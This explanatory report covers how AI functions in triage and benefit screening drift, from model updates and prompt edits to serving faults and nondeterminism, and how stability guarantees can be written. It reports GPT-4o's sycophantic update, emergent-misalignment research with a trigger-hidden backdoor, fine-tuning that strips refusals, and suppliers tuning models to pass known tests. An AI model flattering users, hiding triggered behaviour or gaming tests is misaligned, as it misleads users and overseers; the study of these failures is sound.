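# Guaranteeing stable behaviour in critical AI functions

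## What a guarantee of stable behaviour promises

Hospitals, public agencies and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort referral letters, pick benefit claims for review and rank patients by risk. Suppliers release new models every few months, customers rewrite the instructions, and the incoming cases change, so a system tested in March may behave differently in October. A *stability guarantee* is a promise that stated properties of a function's behaviour will stay within stated limits for a stated period, with a way to check the promise and a consequence for breaking it.

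Such promises matter most for *critical functions*, which are tasks given to an AI system where errors can cause physical harm or wrongly affect a person's legal rights or access to services. The term applies to the task rather than the model, so if a hospital uses one language model to draft its newsletter and sort its referrals, only the sorting is critical.

Emergency triage software affects patients' safety, because a sick patient ranked too low waits while the illness gets worse. Fraud screening can affect people's rights. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an employee approves or declines each high-risk request, and if it is approved, the payment typically arrives a day late. The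 model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. DWP judged the concerns minimal and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it. The Independent Monitoring Authority, a citizens' rights watchdog, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter without further action, according to *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

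European law treats both kinds of task as high-risk. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Human review at the end of the process does not change this classification. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classes a tool that flags benefit applications for fraud review as high-risk, even though a case handler takes over every flagged file, because the flag itself can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension. The legal category is narrower than "critical function". The Commission excludes software that only transcribes poor-quality emergency calls, yet a wrongly transcribed address can send an ambulance to the wrong street.

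### Stability, accuracy, robustness and reliability

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework (now under revision), takes its definitions of three ideas related to stable behaviour from international standards. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

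Stability is closest to reliability, but reliability means performing "as required", whereas a stability check compares a function with its own *baseline*, the recorded behaviour of the version that the customer accepted. If that version performed poorly, a function can be stable and still perform poorly.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models several times on the same tasks and scored how consistently each succeeded or failed. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36, and none give 1 again. A model that always fails therefore scores the same as one that always succeeds, which was intended, so that the measure would not simply repeat the accuracy score. The paper found only small improvements in overall reliability across 24 months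 of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The consistency scores compare repeated runs of one version, so they do not show what happens when a supplier replaces it, but they are good evidence that a customer cannot get consistency just by buying a more capable model.

An update can also improve a function's average performance while failing people it used to serve well. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, using records of 78,475 emergency department visits. They built two successors to an older risk model, one with the same inputs and one that added laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have three hours after arrival. Each model put the riskiest 20% of visits on an alert list, and the researchers counted how many of the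 patients who were later admitted to the hospital were on it.

| Share of admitted patients on the list | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| All admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

In a typical test set, about 889 admitted visits had no laboratory results. The retrained model flagged about 167 of them and the updated one about 38. Most of this drop came from a variable recording whether a patient had any results. Doctors tend to order tests for people who look ill, so a missing test indicates lower risk on average, and untested patients moved down the list even if they were seriously ill. A second hospital's records gave nearly the same result. The overall gain did not require this loss. When Siddappa and colleagues set separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results,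 the list caught 18.7% of the untested admitted patients and still caught 38.1% overall.

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Microsoft's design guideline *Update and adapt cautiously* advises developers to avoid new errors on tasks where the system previously performed well. Retraining the model for everybody can unintentionally introduce such errors. In an experiment on predicting health insurance, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) compared a full replacement with a targeted update, which used the new model only for the subgroup whose results had decayed. Both improved predictions for that subgroup about equally, but the full replacement made predictions worse for another subgroup that the original model had served better. A guarantee that covers only average performance would not rule this out.

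### The parts of a function and the parties behind them

The model is one part of what a customer depends on. Most functions built on a language model have five parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician believes it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

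| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn an input into an output | Model developer |
| Instructions | Text that the model receives ahead of each case | Integrator or deploying organisation; sometimes also the developer or host |
| Retrieved documents | Guidelines, rules or records that the system looks up for a case | Deploying organisation |
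| Tools | Other software that the model can call, such as a search of patient records | Integrator or outside suppliers |
| Serving stack | The hardware and software that run the model and return its outputs | Host |

The *model developer* trains the model. The *host* runs it, and may be the developer or a cloud company; Amazon and Google both offer Anthropic's models on their platforms. An *integrator* builds the product around the model, and the *deploying organisation* uses that product on real cases. The *affected person*, such as a patient or claimant, controls none of the parts and sees only one decision, which is not enough to tell whether an error rate has doubled. Insiders may also see little. For example, DWP does not tell the employee reviewing a request that the model referred it, to guard against bias.

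Providers can make changes that affect an AI system without notifying the organisation that deploys it. *Foundation Model Versioning*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source body for the finance industry, lists changes to default settings, hardware, the hidden instructions a provider adds to every request, and quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to reduce computation. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. After a change to the model, documents or tools, the operator has to retest whatever the change could affect.

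### Pinned versions and aliases

Customers usually choose a hosted model by putting its name in each request. A *pinned version* is an identifier, often with a date in it, that the supplier says will keep referring to the same model. An *alias* is a name that the supplier reassigns to newer models.

An alias and a pinned version can have similar names. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. When a new snapshot comes out, Anthropic typically moves the alias within about a week. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in its consumer product. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that this alias moved on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, and that each time OpenAI recommended using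 other models in production. A hospital that used chat-latest for triage would have had three different models in four months without changing its own code.

Pinning a model version does not guarantee identical behaviour. Anthropic promises not to change the weights and configuration behind a model identifier, but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities. It acknowledges that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Suppliers also fix faults without changing a model's name, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with a bug in how two models read images. FINOS points out that outputs can vary from run to run even when nothing upstream has changed.

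Pins also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company regularly retires older models, with advance notice. For a group of speech-transcription models, the notice was six months, from August 2026 to February 2027. A hospital that wants two years of unchanged behaviour may not get it from a pin.

### Five elements and two invented examples

A usable guarantee has five elements:

- the **property**: which measurable feature of the behaviour the promise covers;
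- the **scope of inputs**: the cases to which it applies;
- the **limit**: how far the property may go;
- the **period**: from when until when;
- the **check with consequence**: who measures, how, and what happens on breach.

Most of what a guarantee requires is ordinary reliability engineering. Pan and colleagues accept a reliability claim only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and comes with documented evidence. A guarantee also sets a consequence for failure, without which the supplier is only predicting how the system will behave.

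Two examples will serve from here on. Both are invented, and so are all their numbers.

A hospital uses a triage function to mark each referral letter urgent or routine. The hospital receives 50,000 letters a year, of which 5,000 are urgent. The function must miss at most 1% of urgent referrals, where a miss is an urgent letter marked routine. That allows 50 misses a year, whereas a limit of 1% of all letters would allow 500.

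A benefits agency receives 100,000 applications a year from two groups, A and B, and uses an AI screener to refer some of them to fraud review. Each group's wrongful referral rate is the percentage of its applications giving no grounds for review that the screener refers anyway. The two rates must differ by less than 2 percentage points, so rates of 4.0% and 6.5% would be too far apart.

| Element | Triage function (invented) | Benefits screener (invented) |
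|---|---|---|
| Property | Share of urgent referrals marked routine | Gap between groups A and B in the share of sound applications referred |
| Scope of inputs | All referral letters to the hospital | All new applications from either group |
| Limit | At most 1% | Below 2 percentage points |
| Period | 12 months from acceptance | 12 months from acceptance |
| Check with consequence | Doctors reread a random sample every month; on breach, nurses read every letter | Caseworkers examine a random sample every quarter; on breach, the agency stops automatic referrals |

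The samples must include letters marked routine and applications that the screener let through. Missed urgent cases are among the routine letters, where nobody would otherwise look for them. The agency also cannot calculate a share of sound applications without knowing how many of them the screener let through.

The screener's property needs an exact definition because "wrongly flagged" has several reasonable meanings. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, compares three of them using the same decisions from the first version of the city's model. Among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, the model flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch ones, a gap of 18 points. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, a gap of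 4 points. Among flagged people, the flag was wrong for 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, so by this measure the Dutch were treated worse. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure. The invented agency uses the first because it is concerned with the risk to a person who has done nothing wrong.

Both hypothetical limits leave gaps. A triage function that marks every letter urgent would miss no urgent letters but would be useless, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms. A screener could easily meet the agency's limit while wrongly referring 30% of one group and 31% of the other, so the agency also needs a ceiling on each group's rate of wrong referrals.

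### An unchanged model and unchanged outcomes

A guarantee of stable behaviour can mean that the model, which is one of the five parts, will not change, or that outcomes for patients and claimants will not get worse. Either promise can hold while the other fails.

Suppose the triage function misses 0.5% of urgent letters in the usual format and 5% of those from a new clinic that writes in shorthand. If the clinic sends a share *s* of the urgent letters, the overall miss rate in per cent is 0.5 × (1 − *s*) + 5 × *s*. At a share of 5%, the rate is about 0.7%, which is within the limit. At 20%, it is 1.4%, or 70 missed patients a year instead of the permitted 50. The rate passes the 1% limit at a share of about 11%. This can happen even if the weights, instructions and serving stack never change. In Amsterdam, the corrected model appeared to treat Western and non-Western nationals almost equally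 on past applications, but in a live pilot in 2023 it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports could not determine the cause of this reversal.

The reverse is just as possible. The supplier may replace the triage model with one that misses 0.4% of ordinary letters and 2% of those in shorthand. If 20% of letters are in shorthand, the overall miss rate is then 0.72%. The replacement makes the hospital's patients safer, even though it breaks any promise to leave the model unchanged.

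The outcome promise can set either a fixed limit or a limit on change from the baseline. If the function missed 0.3% of urgent referrals at acceptance and misses 0.9% a year later, it still meets a fixed limit of 1%, although its miss rate has tripled. A hospital that wants to rule out such an increase has to tie the limit to the baseline and agree a *tolerance margin*, the largest change that both sides will treat as no change.

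The parties are not equally able to make these promises. A developer can keep the weights fixed, but it does not choose the hospital's guidelines or know which clinics will start sending letters. An integrator that guarantees the 1% miss rate takes on that risk, so it will want to see the incoming letters or limit the guarantee to formats it has tested. If the hospital accepts only a promise that the model won't change, it keeps the risk from new clinics.

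## Why an AI function's behaviour changes

In the hypothetical hospital, the miss rate rose because a new clinic sent letters in shorthand. The model's behaviour can also change when the letters stay the same, if somebody retrains it, edits its instructions or changes the servers it runs on, sometimes without expecting to affect its behaviour.

Most of what outsiders know about these causes comes from suppliers' reports on their own failures. Only the supplier can see the training data, the hidden instructions and the servers, so there is rarely a better source. But suppliers chose what to disclose, and they mostly wrote about faults that users had already noticed. The reports therefore explain causes well but give little idea of how often such faults occur.

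### Retraining the model

After training a model on a large body of text, a developer adjusts the model's behaviour in further rounds of *post-training*. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on the weight of each signal.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a retrained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

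The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, testing each change separately would not have been enough to catch the problem.

OpenAI did test the combined model before release:

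| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed question sets covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work was not yet part of its release process. The company released the model because its metrics were good, even though a few testers were uneasy, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weak evidence about sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably pushed the model towards flattery during training.

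On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch.

### Side effects of narrow training

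Customers can retrain models too. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on the customer's own examples, usually to improve one task. It can also change behaviour that the examples didn't cover.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made it follow almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless training sets also weakened its refusals, though less severely. The milder effect matters more to a hospital, which has no reason to train on harmful examples but might well train on its own letters.

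In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers, the model expressed harmful views, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, so the code alone was not the cause. In another version, the harmful answers appeared only when the question contained a particular trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

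OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change in behaviour that involved no harmful data. ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour responses that mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

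The training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some of the model's rewarded responses later became training examples, strengthening the habit. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions.

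Goblins are harmless and easy to count, but the same kind of transfer would be much harder to see in a triage function, where it might be a slight tendency to play down symptoms. None of this work shows how often ordinary fine-tuning damages a critical function. It does give the hospital a reason to retest more than the task it trained the model for. If the hospital fine-tunes a model to sort letters and then tests only letter sorting, it won't learn what happened to the model's refusals.

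### Changed habits and lost ability

When a new version scores worse on a test, the model may have lost an ability, or it may just answer differently. This distinction was central to a well-known dispute over *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so the study measured the effect of moving from one version to the next. It did not test whether a single model changed silently under one name, though some accounts present it as proof of that.

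When GPT-4 was asked whether 500 numbers were prime, the March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), pointed out that every number on the list was prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking any of the numbers. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "not prime".

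Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, using equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and the scores became 84% for March and 51% for June. The June score is about what guessing would give. The March score is too high for a model that gives the same answer every time, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' finding. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to a request to reason step by step, a change in how it tended to respond that made its answers less accurate.

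In the coding test, the share of GPT-4's answers that would run as submitted fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one.

The critics were right that such scores do not show a model becoming less capable, but a change in how the model words its answers may still harm a customer. Suppose the hospital's software expects the single word "urgent" and files anything else as routine. If a new version of the model writes "This referral is urgent", it has sorted the letter correctly, but the software files the letter as routine and the patient has to wait.

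### Instructions, settings and product software

Changing an AI function's instructions requires no training and can alter its behaviour at once. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited Grok's *system prompt*, its standing instructions. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

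xAI already had a review process for such edits, but whoever made this one got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025 as well, after Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) also notes the repeated explanation. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, promised stricter controls on edits and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. Publication helps outsiders only if the published text is the text that is actually running.

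An edit that has gone through testing can do damage too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and related products:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Software meant to clear old reasoning once from an idle session | 26 March | 10 April |
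| Instruction to write shorter responses | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning default after its tests showed much shorter waits and slightly worse results. It told users about the change, and they could switch back. Most kept the new default, but enough complained that Anthropic reversed the decision. In a hospital, the people affected by a new default may not be able to change it.

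The reasoning-history fault was an ordinary software bug. After a session had been idle for an hour, the program deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn instead of only once, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it, and they needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

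The instruction to write less seems the most worrying of the three for anyone who relies on a test suite. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. After complaints, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

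None of this affected customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. The models had not changed, so Anthropic would not have broken a promise to leave them unchanged.

### Faults in the serving stack

Faults in how a supplier runs a model can also change its behaviour, even when the model and its instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such faults, which degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025.

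On 5 August, Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so the same model was much less reliable through one channel than through another.

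Averages also hid differences between users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users had a run of bad responses while most saw nothing unusual.

A hospital might notice little when requests go to the wrong server. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its triage function normally misses 0.5% of urgent letters, but misses 5% when a request is misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall miss rate is 0.536%, or about two extra missed patients a year. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 1.22%, above the hospital's limit of 1%. But if that lasts only an hour, the monthly average will hardly change.

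The other two faults arose in the software that selects each word. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to characters that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese text could appear in an English response. The other was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Claude's servers used a fast approximate method to find the most probable words, and the compiler fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. The same request could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

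Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases to small groups did not catch the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still pass. The company also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the case as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the misrouting began, although the routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon's platform.

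### Why identical requests get different answers

The same request can produce different outputs even when nothing is faulty and nobody has changed anything. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model gives a score to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but in practice they often do not.

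The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230. The same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Chips keep more digits than this, but the order of addition still affects their results, and a language model does an enormous amount of addition.

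The order in which a chip adds numbers varies mainly with the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together, because the batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's many cores finish at unpredictable times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that this was not the main explanation. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but a hospital cannot control who else is using the server.

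Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference can lead to quite different text later.

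For a function that labels letters "urgent" or "routine", rounding should change the answer only when the two scores are nearly equal. This happens with borderline letters, where an error is most likely anyway. If the function writes out its reasoning before it decides, rounding can change the text at more points.

### The cost and limits of deterministic serving

A *deterministic* server always returns the same output for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the basic calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 responses about Feynman were then identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

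Later estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a server vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) added a deterministic mode to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and measured an average slowdown of about 34%. It recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) looked at a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. The server's output fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay, using calculations written specially for one family of Nvidia chips.

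These tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for the slowdown. The slowdown does seem to be shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster standard calculations and instead controls the size and shape of the batches. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-independent method, and worked best when many requests arrived at once and all needed deterministic answers. Even the slowest of these methods would be fast enough for a hospital that sorts about 140 letters a day. Finding a host that offers one is likely to be harder.

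A "deterministic" setting may also deliver less than its name implies. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the special modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. They changed the batch, the way the server split up a long prompt, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request, and then checked whether the model's scores matched exactly. These are the results for vLLM with one of the two calculation methods they tried:

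| Model and mode | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Stored work reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 177 of 296 matched | 49 of 90 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 11 of 14 |

The mode worked perfectly for Llama but failed for Gemma, so a customer who had tested it only on Llama would have been wrong to rely on it for Gemma. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the chosen word, and Qin and colleagues do not treat every mismatch as a bug. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they support it with a machine-checked proof. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly, and the system runs on only one chip at a time.

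Even perfect determinism would not make a function's behaviour stable. Qin and colleagues' guarantee for Vosti applies to one fixed configuration, and does not carry over to other hardware or compiler versions. Determinism would not have prevented the GPT-4o update, which changed the model, or the Grok incidents, which followed changes to the text the model received. It also does not ensure that nearly identical inputs get the same answer. If a doctor adds a comma to a referral letter, the function may give a different answer.

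A function can also be stable without being deterministic. If the triage function gives varying answers on a few borderline letters but its miss rate for urgent letters stays at 0.5% each month, it meets the hospital's limit. Determinism does make diagnosis easier. If the hospital resends an old letter to a truly deterministic server and gets a different answer, it knows that something in the configuration has changed. If the answer is the same, it may still be wrong, and resending the letter will not correct it.

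## Writing down the behaviour that must stay stable

Whether a function has stayed as stable as promised depends on what the parties wrote down. A *behaviour specification* is a written, testable statement of which properties must hold, on which inputs and within which limits. "The system will continue to perform reliably" is not a specification, because no test could prove it false.

### Six promises, from strongest to weakest

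A supplier can promise anything from "we will not touch the files" to "it will never do this one thing".

| Promise | What it rules out | What it lets through | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same files | Retraining or replacing the model | Server faults, new kinds of letter | Whoever holds the files |
| Same output distribution | Any change in how likely each answer is | Old errors, new kinds of letter | Customer, roughly, by repeated sampling |
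| Same decision on listed cases | Changes on those cases | Changes on all other cases | Customer, cheaply |
| Measured property within a tolerance margin | A clear decline from the baseline | Errors that move from one patient to another | Anyone with correctly labelled cases |
| Performance floor | Results below a fixed level | A slide from good results down to the floor | Anyone with correctly labelled cases |
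| Rule never broken | One named failure | Everything else | A program, if the rule is exact |

A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can check the model's files for changes by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file does. A customer of a hosted model cannot check the files and has to trust the host. Even a true promise that the files were unchanged would not have helped Anthropic's customers in August 2025, when requests went to the wrong servers.

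A promise about the output distribution covers such faults. If the function marks a borderline letter urgent in 90 runs out of 100, it must keep doing so at about that rate. The customer can estimate the rate only for letters it sends many times, so it can find a difference but never prove that none exists.

Listed cases are easier. The hospital keeps a *regression suite*, a fixed set of test cases that it reruns after every change. But a supplier who knows the cases can tune the model to pass them.

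Margins and floors apply to averages, which can improve while some people fare worse, as patients without laboratory results did in Siddappa and colleagues' simulation.

"Never" covers the least behaviour of any word in the table, and testing cannot establish it. A function that breaks a rule once in 50,000 letters will probably pass 10,000 tests. Software outside the model can block a forbidden output if a program can recognise one, so it can enforce "Never delete a letter". "Never mark a suspected heart attack as routine" is really a miss rate with a limit of zero, and outside software cannot enforce it because recognising a suspected heart attack is the task itself.

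The order is only rough. Identical files can still produce different outputs, and even if the same letter always gets the same output, the miss rate can rise above 1% when a new clinic starts writing in shorthand. A hospital therefore needs several of these promises together.

### Contracts from ordinary software

In the 1980s and 1990s Bertrand Meyer developed *design by contract*, in which programmers write down how a piece of code should behave using three kinds of condition. A *precondition* must hold before the code runs, a *postcondition* must hold when it finishes, and an *invariant* must hold throughout. For a function that calculates square roots, the precondition is that the input is not negative, and the postcondition is that the result squared equals the input. For a bank account, an invariant might be that the balance never falls below the overdraft limit.

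Machine Learning Times' *Machine Learning Models are Missing Contracts* explains that other developers can then use the code without testing or inspecting it. They also know that if the precondition fails, the postcondition is no longer guaranteed. This protects the supplier. If the triage contract has the precondition "letters in a format tested at acceptance", the supplier is not in breach when the function misreads shorthand, and the hospital has to send those letters elsewhere.

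Conditions on free text are harder to check. A program can check that a number is not negative, but a condition such as "the letter contains enough information to judge urgency" needs a reader, as does a postcondition such as "the reply is polite". Developers often use a second language model as the judge, and that model then also needs a pinned version and its own tests. The same letter may also pass on one run and fail on the next, so the conditions have to specify a probability instead of "always".

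*Agents*, which are AI systems that use software tools to work through several steps, pose a further problem because their results depend on other systems. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) handles this by pairing each guarantee with an assumption. In its example, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. The check uses the agent's tool calls, which a program can read exactly.

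### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapted Meyer's scheme to agents by separating hard constraints from soft ones. Violating a hard constraint even once, for example by leaking personal data, breaches the contract. An agent may violate a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers soon enough. The contract also lists preconditions and, for each soft violation, a corrective action, such as telling the model which rule it broke and asking it to try again.

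Bhardwaj's central definition is *(p, δ, k)-satisfaction*. Here *p* is the smallest acceptable probability of success, δ is the share of soft constraints that may fail at any moment, and *k* is the number of steps allowed for recovery. As an example, suppose the benefits agency runs an assistant that chats with applicants for ten turns to collect missing documents. It has two hard rules (never reveal another applicant's data, never announce a refusal) and ten soft ones about clarity and tone. With *p* = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 2, the contract requires that:

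- in at least 99% of conversations, the assistant breaks neither hard rule at any turn;
- in at least 99% of conversations, whenever fewer than nine of the ten soft rules hold, at least nine hold again within two turns.

Breaking one soft rule is therefore always acceptable. Breaking two at turn 4 is acceptable if the assistant recovers by turn 6, but breaking two at turn 10 is a failure because no turns remain for recovery. Each requirement may fail in 1% of conversations, so both are guaranteed to hold together in only 98% of them. The hard requirement is also stricter than it looks, because if turns are independent, about 99.9% of turns must be clean for 99% of ten-turn conversations to be clean.

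Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. Over 100 steps, the chance of no violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent repairs 95% of violations in time, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. The second figure includes runs in which violations occurred but were repaired. Repair is good enough for a rude sentence, but it does not help an applicant whose data the assistant has already shown to a stranger.

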